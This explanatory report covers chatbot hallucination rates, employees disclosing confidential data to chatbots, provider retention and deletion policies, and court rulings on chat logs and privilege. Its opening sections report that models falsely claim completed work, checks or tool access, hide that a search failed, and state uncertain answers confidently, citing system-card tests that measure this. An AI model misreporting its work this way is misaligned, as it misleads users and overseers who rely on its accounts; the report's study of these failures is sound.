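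Transluce suggested that lost reasoning is another cause. Models like o3 write out private reasoning before they answer, and this text drops out of the context window before the next turn. If the user then asks how the model reached its answer, the model no longer has that reasoning and produces a plausible account of how someone would have reached it. The Axios reporter asked this kind of question in following up on the source of the Wealthfront figures. But ChatGPT had already credited the figures to a deck, so lost reasoning can explain only the later embellishments.

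Providers now test for invented actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of completed work, checks or access to tools. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra misreported its work a quarter as often as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false claims of completed tasks than in earlier Claude models, and fewer "input hallucinations", in which a model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. Anthropic's result is an average over about 4,100 investigations per model. Other AI models conducted these investigations, each of which generally contained many conversations.

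### Search, sources and training to abstain

Web search helps when the answer is on the web. *GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives OpenAI's average hallucination rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025 as 10.9%, and lower when the model could browse. If a deck was never published, a search can return only other material, and ordinary scoring still rewards a guess more than an admission that the search failed. A model also has to know what to look for. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announces a test by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP", where a model might search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user plainly means Model Context Protocol.

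Search can also fail outright. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention this. OpenAI reported that, at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The test was run without the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its products to discourage such deception.

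A model given the right documents does not have to guess what they say, but it can still misreport them, as Deloitte's false references suggest. Longer reasoning helps when a model can work out the answer step by step, as in counting letters, but such steps cannot recover a revenue figure that was never in the training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while the reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and found one.

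Training a model to abstain deals more directly with missing facts, but the model may also decline questions it would have answered correctly. On a test of factual knowledge across languages, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, said it was unsure more than half the time (55.2%) and gave wrong answers 12.1% of the time, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card. A model may also be unsure without telling the user. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

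OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report afterwards when it has broken instructions or taken a shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in only 2.9%. In another 11%, it confessed to a hallucination that had not occurred. More than a fifth of its confessions were therefore false, so a confession gives a reader reason to check a document but does not establish that the document is invented. The method also can't reveal errors the model has no means of recognising.

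### Error rates in late 2026

A single error rate can be misleading because tests count different things. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The two rates can differ this much because a response usually contains many claims.

The most informative public test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), separates wrong answers from refusals. It tested models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. Scores run from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstentions count as zero. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided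 by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These two figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is nearly 70% of the questions it did not get right, and that share is its hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but was far more likely to give a false answer when it lacked the right one.

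The test's results from before the October revision aren't directly comparable, but they show the same split. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to Live in the Future. Because that rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. Claude Fable 5 later ranked first for accuracy but only fifteenth for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*

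Anthropic ran the public part of the same test on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. The model had to answer without web search or documents. Its net score was 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. This was slightly lower than the earlier Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error. Anthropic explains that the newer model declined to answer less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

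OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the launch announcement of 3 September first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later that day, then restored the original ones by the next evening. It told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and setup. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

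The system card's factual test uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for errors in earlier models' answers, with identifying details removed. OpenAI checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. Because the conversations were chosen for difficulty, OpenAI expects the absolute error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. An earlier model, o3, did worse than its predecessor, o1. In 2025 it hallucinated on 33% of questions in an OpenAI test about people, compared with 16% for o1.

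None of these rates measures how often a chatbot invents an internal company document. AA-Omniscience draws its questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, so every question has an answer that somebody could look up. Anthropic's test of false premises is closer to this situation, because a user who asks what is in a nonexistent memo has also assumed something untrue. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview rejected the false premise in 80% of cases, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6.

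## Disclosure: what employees give to chatbots and when it counts as a breach

The purchasing manager disclosed her firm's $41 unit price to the provider as soon as she pasted the draft contract into the chatbot. Pasting a secret into an outside chatbot always discloses it to the provider, whether the account is business or personal. The price would be exposed only if it then reached the public, a rival buyer or someone else who could use it against the firm, for example through a careless share link, a break-in at the provider, or a later model that repeats the text.

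A firm can often establish disclosure from the employee's chat history. Exposure is harder to establish, and harder still to rule out, because a copy may be on the web somewhere the searchers didn't look.

### Cases from public bodies

Companies seldom publish details of what their staff have pasted, so the best-documented disclosures come from public agencies and their regulators.

In December 2023 the department that runs child protection in Victoria, Australia, reported a privacy incident to the state's information commissioner (OVIC). A worker had used ChatGPT to draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges of sexual offences. OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) found that the worker had entered names and details of the risk assessment. OVIC treated this alone as an unauthorised disclosure, because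 the information had left the department's control and OpenAI could decide what to do with it. OVIC did not have to show that anyone at OpenAI had read the text or passed it on.

The same use of ChatGPT also put a dangerous error into the court report. The department already had information that the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes, but the report cited the doll in the parents' favour, as an example of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. A legal officer noticed the report's deficiencies before a further hearing about a week later, and they did not change the outcome of the case. A business account with better contract terms could have kept the names under the department's control, but it would not have prevented this error.

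OVIC also looked at how common the practice was. Nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13%, had opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023, but the department could not tell what they typed there. An internal review of a year's cases from the worker's unit found 100 with signs that staff might have used ChatGPT to draft documents. The department later argued that OVIC had not found any staff using such tools to write content for sensitive work. OVIC replied that it had made that finding, on the balance of probabilities.

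Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the Reconstruction Authority in neighbouring New South Wales uploaded an Excel spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It listed applicants to a scheme that buys back, rebuilds or raises flood-prone homes, and its more than 12,000 rows included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. When the authority announced the breach that October, iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave the number of people affected as up to 3,000. After forensic analysis, the NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* put it at 2,031.

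The authority's first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, reported no evidence that the information had become public but added that this "cannot be ruled out". The authority's later page reports no evidence that the data is online or that a third party has accessed it, and rates the risk of misuse as low. The authority must mean a third party other than OpenAI, since the same page calls ChatGPT a third-party platform. Government analysts have been searching the internet and the dark web for copies. They could find a file that somebody has posted or put up for sale, but they could not tell from these searches whether a reviewer at OpenAI opened it or whether the company used it for training.

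The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned in August 2024 that it had received several breach notices about employees who gave personal data to chatbots. In one case, somebody at a general practice entered patients' medical details against the practice's rules. In another, an employee of a telecoms company entered a file that included customers' addresses. The authority said that if an organisation's own policy allows staff to use the chatbot this way, it has not had a data breach, but it may well still be breaking the law.

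### The 93% rise

These cases don't show how often employees disclose sensitive material, but disclosure seems to have become far more common. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, June 2026) reported that the amount of sensitive data employees upload to AI tools had almost doubled. The article's summary describes a 93% increase in employees "attempting to upload sensitive data".

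The 93% figure comes from the *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) by Zscaler, a security company whose customers send their internet traffic through its systems. It is the growth from 2024 to 2025 in all the data that those customers sent to AI applications, which came to 18,033 terabytes. The total includes harmless text, such as a lunch invitation that an employee runs through the writing assistant Grammarly, as well as confidential data, such as a customer list. Zscaler (2026) announced the report, which uses data from about 9,000 organisations, on 27 January, although Palmer dates it to 17 June.

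Palmer attributes over half of the transfers to Grammarly and ChatGPT, but Zscaler's volumes for the two, 3,615 and 2,021 terabytes, add up to only 31% of the total. Palmer's figure apparently leaves out traffic that Zscaler recognised as AI-related but could not match to a known application.

Zscaler has a separate count for sensitive data, taken from data loss prevention software, which scans outgoing text for items such as card numbers and can block it. Between June and December 2025 this software recorded 410 million violations involving ChatGPT, and Zscaler puts the yearly increase at 99%. Zscaler defines a violation as an attempted disclosure that the software stopped, so the count leaves out data that got through because no rule covered it or because the employee used her own phone.

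The count also depends on what customers tell the software to look for. People's names are the most common violation, ahead of American social security numbers, though a name is not always confidential. Grammarly received more data than any other application but is not among the ten with the most violations, perhaps partly because customers blocked more than half of its traffic outright. Employees used AI tools more, but violations on ChatGPT grew about as fast as the total volume of data, so the figures give little reason to think that employees became more careless.

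### Approved tools and the BlackFog survey

BlackFog sells software that monitors and blocks the data firms send to AI tools. The title of its press release of 4 November 2026 gives the main finding of a survey: *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (McCague, 2026). The survey covered 400 people responsible for IT security at companies with more than 500 employees, half in Britain and half in the United States, according to *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026). Among those whose organisations had experienced an exposure, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved.

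Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, writes that 77% of incidents involved approved tools. BlackFog's chief executive, whom both articles quote, told Mitchell that the figure was 77% of the organisations that reported an exposure. A company with ten incidents would therefore be included in the 77% even if only one involved an approved tool. The 77% corresponds to about 145 companies, or 36% of everyone surveyed.

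The figure also doesn't mean that approved tools are more dangerous than others. Zscaler reports that approved tools account for most of the AI activity at its customers, so they would be involved in many incidents even if each use were safer. Neither article explains whether data had to reach anyone beyond the provider to count as an "exposure". Only 48% of respondents said their organisation could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so the others could report only what they happened to discover.

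*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a lower figure from IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, which found that one organisation in five had suffered a breach because of unapproved AI. But IBM studies organisations that have already had a breach of some kind, so its figure does not apply to firms in general.

### What employees admit

Employees can report pasting data into chatbots even when their employers' software doesn't detect it. In April 2026 the polling firm Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers for PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations. The respondents worked outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 34% had entered customer data into public AI tools, and that 31% had entered financial information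 or confidential documents or strategies.

More attention went to the finding that 66% had used AI at work although they believed company policy did not permit it. Janke first gives this as a share of all office professionals and later as a share of those who have used AI. In *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*, which appears to draw on the same survey, Hale (2026) states in a headline that most people "are now using" unauthorised tools, but the respondents had said only that they had used them at some time.

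In this survey, 72% of respondents at companies with 1,500 or more employees had used AI in ways they believed broke company policy, but only 27% had entered customer data. At smaller companies, fewer respondents had broken the rules, yet 40% had entered customer data. The number of employees who use unapproved tools is therefore a poor guide to how much sensitive text they enter into them.

Other surveys asked different questions and got broadly similar results. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* covers a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and CybSafe. In it, 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employers' knowledge, though this seems to be a share of AI users, not of all workers. *Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the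 world, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employers' policies. More people used free public tools (70%) than tools their employer provided (42%), and some evidently used both.

### Independent measurements

Grosse and Ebert, academic researchers who do not sell monitoring software, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024 for people who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Of the 601 who did so at work, 28.8% reported entering nothing sensitive and another 22.3% said they always edited sensitive details out. The remaining 49% edited them out sometimes, rarely or never, including 18.8% who never did.

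About half of regular users at work leave sensitive details in their prompts at least some of the time. This is higher than PagerDuty's figures for customer data and financial material, but "sensitive" covers more. Very few admitted to the worst kinds of disclosure, and more than 92% said they had never entered a password, passport number or bank account at work. The questions about types of data focused on personal details, so the answers show little about contracts, prices or source code of the kind Samsung's engineers pasted in 2023.

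Grosse and Ebert acknowledge that people may understate what they share because they are embarrassed or don't notice that it is sensitive. More than half of the full sample of 906 users did not know that a provider could use their data to improve its models, and three quarters were unsure whether they could opt out. Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026), in *Chat First, Worry Later*, found similarly poor knowledge among 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work in early 2024. Those whose employers had an AI policy knew more, either because employees may learn from the policies or because better-informed organisations may be more likely to have one.

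Researchers can read actual conversations instead of relying on people's memories. *Trust No Bot* (2024) analysed WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges that users had agreed to share. It detected potentially identifying information in over 70% of queries, even though the collection's makers had already removed some. That is far more than people admit to in surveys, but a detector that looks for names cannot always tell whose they are. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), which studied shared ChatGPT conversations, notes that real people's names can be hard to tell from fictional ones. It also found users who pasted entire data tables for analysis, gave away other people's details, and included information that the task did not require, as in the case of the New South Wales spreadsheet.

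These logs come from volunteers, who knew that strangers might read what they wrote, and the logs mix personal conversations with work. Nobody has a comparable set of conversations from ordinary offices. Software such as Zscaler's could supply one, since it monitors actual traffic from thousands of firms, but it covers only devices and connections that the firm controls. Surveys can also cover employees' own phones, but they rely on employees to answer accurately. None of these methods can track a document after it reaches the provider, so none of them measures exposure.

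### Four legal tests for one paste

Whether a disclosure is a breach depends on which law applies. Suppose the manager's draft contract also includes the name and mobile number of the supplier's sales manager, and that the two firms have signed a non-disclosure agreement covering the price. An annex describes a valve that her own firm has designed but not yet patented. Her one paste now raises four separate legal questions. (If the draft also contained a lawyer's advice, she might have put legal privilege at risk as well.)

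Trade secret law protects valuable business information only while its owner tries to keep it secret. American federal law requires "reasonable measures", and a 2016 European Union directive requires "reasonable steps". A firm can share a secret with a supplier or a data centre and keep its rights if the recipient must keep it confidential. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no such duty loses the right to it.

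A chatbot provider's terms for individual users usually contain no promise to keep a company's secrets, so pasting one into a personal account appears to put its trade-secret protection at risk. The firm can answer that an employee disclosed the information without permission and that it is still unknown to the trade. How well this argument works depends on what the firm did beforehand. If it had banned personal accounts, trained its staff and offered a safer tool, it has a respectable case. If it knew that most of its staff ignored the ban and did nothing about it, a rival's lawyer will argue that it took no reasonable measures to protect the secret.

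**Personal data.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". The data doesn't have to become public. An employer must keep a record of every breach. It must also notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must tell the people affected too. An employer that disclosed a sales manager's work number would probably only have to record the breach. The disclosure of the Dutch patients' medical details was much more serious.

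Under Victoria's law, OVIC instead considered whether the department had taken reasonable steps to protect the data and keep it accurate. It found serious contraventions because the department had no specific rules or training on chatbots and no technical barrier to using them. Under that test, an organisation can be at fault for failing to take reasonable steps before an employee enters anything into a chatbot.

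The non-disclosure agreement is a contract, so whether the firm has breached it depends on its wording. A typical agreement lets each side share the information only with employees and advisers who need it and who must also keep it confidential. A chatbot provider is neither an employee nor an adviser, so the firm breaches such an agreement as soon as the manager submits the text, even if no one ever reads it. The firm is responsible even though she disobeyed its instructions. If the text is never exposed, the supplier may find it hard to prove a financial loss, but it could ask a court to order the firm to have the text deleted, or it could stop negotiating.

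A patent office will refuse a patent if the invention was already public when the inventor applied. Under the European Patent Convention, telling one person can make an invention public if that person is free to pass the information on. The patent attorneys Marks & Clerk argue that pasting a description of an invention into ChatGPT is likely to count as public disclosure, even if nobody reads it, because OpenAI's staff can review conversations and have signed no confidentiality agreement with the user.

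This is a law firm's opinion, apparently from ChatGPT's early days, not a ruling. One argument against it is that a board of appeal of the European Patent Office decided in 2012 (case T 2/09) that an e-mail's content had not become public merely because the e-mail had travelled over the internet. A chat log that a few employees may open for limited purposes also seems to fall short of publication. But those employees have permission to read the log, unlike somebody who intercepts an e-mail. The manager's firm would be wise to file its application first. American law generally disregards an inventor's own disclosures in the year before filing, but Europe has no such general grace period.

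The type of account affects all four answers, mainly because business terms normally require the provider to keep the customer's text confidential and to process personal data only on the customer's instructions.

| Legal test | Manager's personal account | Firm's business account |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret in the valve design | At risk; depends on the firm's precautions | Normally survives |
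| Personal data breach under EU law | Yes, though perhaps too minor to notify | Normally no, if the firm authorised this use |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Almost certainly broken | Depends on whether the agreement permits disclosure to service providers |
| Public disclosure of the invention | Arguable in Europe | Normally no |

A business account's protection is least certain when the information is covered by a non-disclosure agreement. The provider promises confidentiality to the manager's firm, but the supplier never agreed that the provider could have the price. An agreement that lets each side share information with contractors who owe the same duty of confidence would probably cover a chatbot provider, but one that allows sharing only with employees and professional advisers would not.

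A firm also needs to know which account the manager used. In a BlackFog (2026) survey of 2,000 people, published in January, 34% admitted using free versions of tools their company had approved. An employee who does this may believe she is following the rules because the tool has the same name as the approved one. But the text she pastes goes to the provider under its terms for individuals, and the firm's confidentiality clause does not cover it.

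## Retention: what providers keep and who can obtain it

Retention is the provider's storage of prompts, answers and uploads, such as the purchasing manager's contract, after a conversation ends. A provider can store a chat without training a model on it. OpenAI may hold a temporary chat for up to 30 days but excludes it from training, and Microsoft keeps chat history in the Copilot app it updated in August 2026 but does not use it to train the underlying models. But if a provider has already trained a model on the manager's contract, deleting the chat removes the log and leaves the model unchanged.

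Some settings control both training and retention. When the user of a personal Gemini account turns off "Keep Activity", Google stops training on new chats and keeps them for only 72 hours. Opting out of training at OpenAI does not change how long chats are kept, and a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it.

### How long providers keep a chat

Most providers mention 30 days, but they count from different moments. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* starts the count when the user deletes a saved chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* also counts from deletion. The company's 2025 *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* promised a "30-day data retention period" to users who refuse training, which a reader could easily misread as meaning that their chats vanish after a month. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*,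 the count starts as soon as the text arrives only when a firm's own software calls the model through the programming interface.

The table lists the retention periods that providers had published as of early December 2026. Google's notice dates from May. Microsoft's 18-month period applies only to people who have not moved to the updated Copilot app.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
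|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat, personal account | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months, or 3, 36 or no limit if the user chooses | 18 months in the older Copilot app |
| After the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it | — |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in business accounts | 72 hours | — |
| Company workspace | Until someone deletes it; Enterprise owners can set 90 days or more | Indefinitely in Enterprise, unless the customer sets a period | Separate Workspace terms | As long as the employer decides |
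| Programming interface | Up to 30 days, longer for some functions | Up to 30 days, longer for some functions | Separate cloud terms | Samples flagged for human review, plus whatever the customer stores |
| Zero data retention | Approved customers, for some functions | Eligible customers, with limits on the strongest models | Separate cloud terms | Approved customers can switch off storage for abuse review |

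A business account can keep chats longer than a personal one. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025) warns companies that a short retention period limits the chats ChatGPT can refer back to, and the shortest period an Enterprise owner can choose is 90 days. If the manager had used a temporary chat on her personal account, OpenAI would normally have deleted the contract sooner than from a workspace on the 90-day setting. The workspace would still be the better place for the contract, because OpenAI owes the firm confidentiality there.

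### What deletion leaves behind

If the manager deletes the chat, ChatGPT removes it from her account immediately, and OpenAI cannot restore it for her. But if she uploaded the contract as a file, ChatGPT may have saved a separate copy in her account's Library, and deleting the chat does not delete that copy. A file she added to a project stays until she deletes the file or the project.

Copies of a chat that the provider has separated from the user's name can also survive deletion. OpenAI's promise to delete within 30 days excludes any chat it has already "de-identified and disassociated" from the account. If the user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years, although it promises not to train future models on a chat the user has deleted. It also uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. These tools can recognise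 a phone number by its form, but a confidential price, such as $41 per unit, has the same form as any other price.

Users can unintentionally lengthen retention by rating an answer. If the manager clicks the thumbs-down button because Claude got the notice period wrong, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. Even when Keep Activity is off, Google collects the feedback along with up to the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploaded files, and keeps what its staff review for up to three years.

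Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage rules, and keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years. A chat about an ordinary supply contract is unlikely to be flagged, but one in which a security team asks Claude to examine malicious software might be.

The employer may also hold a copy. Microsoft stores employees' Copilot prompts and answers in a hidden folder of each user's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. If an employee deletes a chat before the employer's retention period ends, the copy moves to a second hidden folder and remains searchable. Deletion can take 16 days even when the employer chooses to delete everything after one. When someone leaves the company, Microsoft keeps any messages subject to a retention policy in an inactive mailbox. Employers can also set Microsoft's system to capture what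 staff type into ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, so using an outside chatbot may leave a record with both the employer and the chatbot's provider.

### Who may read stored chats

OpenAI and Google both let staff and contractors read some consumer chats, as the manager's case showed. Microsoft has people review some conversations from the older Copilot app to improve the product and investigate abuse, and users cannot opt out of human review. Outside research organisations that work with Microsoft can also review conversation logs to study, for example, how people search for extremist content.

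Business services limit human review more tightly. When companies run models through Microsoft's cloud service, reviewers can see only text that Microsoft's systems have flagged or that forms part of a potentially abusive pattern. The reviewers are Microsoft employees who need a manager's approval for access, and those who handle text from European deployments work in Europe. According to an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and Outlook, was opted out of human abuse review.

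By default, no employee can read retained business chats with Anthropic's most capable models, according to the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged chats, and software records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

Customers have to take most of this on trust. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists several recognised security certifications, and independent firms audit the company's systems. But customers cannot learn from a certificate how many chats staff opened last month or whose chats they were.

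An employee's managers may be more interested in her chats than anyone at the provider is. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI in May 2026 removed a statement that only end users could view their conversations within an organisation. Under the new wording, workspace administrators can view, export and delete those conversations.

### Why providers want the text, and zero data retention

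Providers store chats partly because users expect to be able to return to them. They also keep some material for legal reasons. American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible examples. The most disputed reason for storing chats is to detect misuse. A criminal can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, or spread them over several accounts, and a provider that discards every request after answering it can't connect them.

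Firms with strict confidentiality duties can ask for zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as a promise to approved API customers that OpenAI will not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI ordinarily keeps both in an abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days. Under zero data retention, it leaves the customer's text out of that log and does not store answers even if the customer's software instructs it to.

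Zero data retention covers fewer functions than its name suggests. OpenAI's guide for developers lists functions that keep text even when it is on, including uploaded files, saved conversations and batches of requests waiting to be processed. If a firm's software uploads the supply contract as a file, the contract is therefore stored despite the zero-retention agreement. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate results on its machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. If the model passes text to another company's service, that company's rules apply. After written notice, OpenAI may also withdraw the arrangement from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, and its staff may then read text that its software flags.

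On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and began requiring 30 days' storage. It argued that some attacks and espionage campaigns become visible only across many requests. Many business customers objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies in regulated industries found the models difficult to use on these terms. A bank, for example, has to notify its clients and change contracts when another company starts holding its data. Customers also wanted their own cleared staff, rather than Anthropic's, to review anything that included privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

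Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Anthropic's retention requirement led Microsoft to restrict its staff's use of the models. Willing overstates the reach of the General Data Protection Regulation by writing that storing proprietary data violates it. The regulation covers personal data, and it allows a company to store that data for a limited time if it has a lawful reason.

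OpenAI announced an alternative in August and Anthropic followed within weeks. In both designs, the log can be kept in cloud storage that the customer controls, while the provider's automated systems check it for patterns of misuse. OpenAI receives only an alert with the category and severity of the problem. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

Anthropic's change was narrower than Willing's headline suggests. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default minimum retention period of 30 days for all six models it listed. Eligible customers can have zero data retention with the three Fable models, but only for their own internal applications and for a limited time, and Anthropic may withdraw the offer. The new design weakens Anthropic's earlier case that it had to hold the text itself, but still rests on the premise that somebody must. Customers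 who take the option keep a log that zero data retention would not otherwise have included, and anyone, including a court, can ask them for it.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of whether the chatbot reproduced their articles, and argued that people who used it to get round a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

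The order required OpenAI to keep chats that it had promised users it would delete. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the accounts affected: the Free, Plus and Pro plans, the Team plan for smaller companies, and the programming interface without zero data retention. The order did not affect the Enterprise and Edu plans, or text that OpenAI had never logged because of zero data retention.

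Users learned of this only after it had begun. VentureBeat quotes one who asked, in a post viewed more than a million times, whether "my deleted chatgpt chats are actually not deleted". The software engineer Simon Willison suggested that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect. OpenAI called the demand a sweeping overreach and appealed. Its description of the plaintiffs' motives should be treated with some caution because it was a party to the case, but the order did conflict with its privacy terms.

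OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October the company reported that it still held some data from April to September 2025 because The New York Times continued to demand it. It said only a small legal and security team could open this data. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

A preservation order only requires a company to keep evidence, and the next dispute was over which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The plaintiffs sought 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI later asked to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He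 reasoned that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls the government secretly records. He also found that users were sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access.

The sample came from consumer accounts, so it could contain a contract, including its unit price, that an employee had pasted into a chat. The likely harm is small, since the newspapers' lawyers have no use for the price and are not allowed to pass it on. A supplier in a dispute with the manager's firm would have far more use for her chat, and could request it directly from the firm rather than from OpenAI.

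### Whether chats with a chatbot are privileged

American law shields some documents from the other side in a lawsuit. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that a party or its representatives prepare for litigation. During the 2025 dispute over the logs, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a similar "AI privilege", but no such privilege exists. Two rulings from February 2026 apply the existing rules to chatbots and reach different results.

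In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors in New York charged Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, with fraud. After learning he was under investigation, he had used a personal Claude account to work through possible defences, and he later gave the results to his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home and seized his devices, so the government did not need Anthropic's log.

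Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect his prompts and the answers, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, so he was not consulting it on their behalf, and sending them the documents afterwards did not make the documents privileged. Work-product protection did not apply because he had prepared the documents on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

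In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan employment case, the plaintiff represented herself and used ChatGPT to prepare. The company she was suing asked the court to order her to hand over her prompts and the answers. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused. A party without a lawyer can still claim work-product protection, and she loses it only by disclosing the material to her opponent or in a way likely to let the opponent get it. Patti regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not disclose her material to an adversary.

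The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Warner was acting as her own lawyer and claimed work-product protection, whereas Heppner had lawyers who played no part in his chats. The judges do seem to disagree about the legal effect of giving text to a provider. Judge Rakoff's point about confidentiality is the most open to challenge, because e-mail providers also reserve the right to hand messages to the authorities, and clients do not lose privilege by e-mailing their lawyers. His ruling would stand without that point because Claude is not a lawyer.

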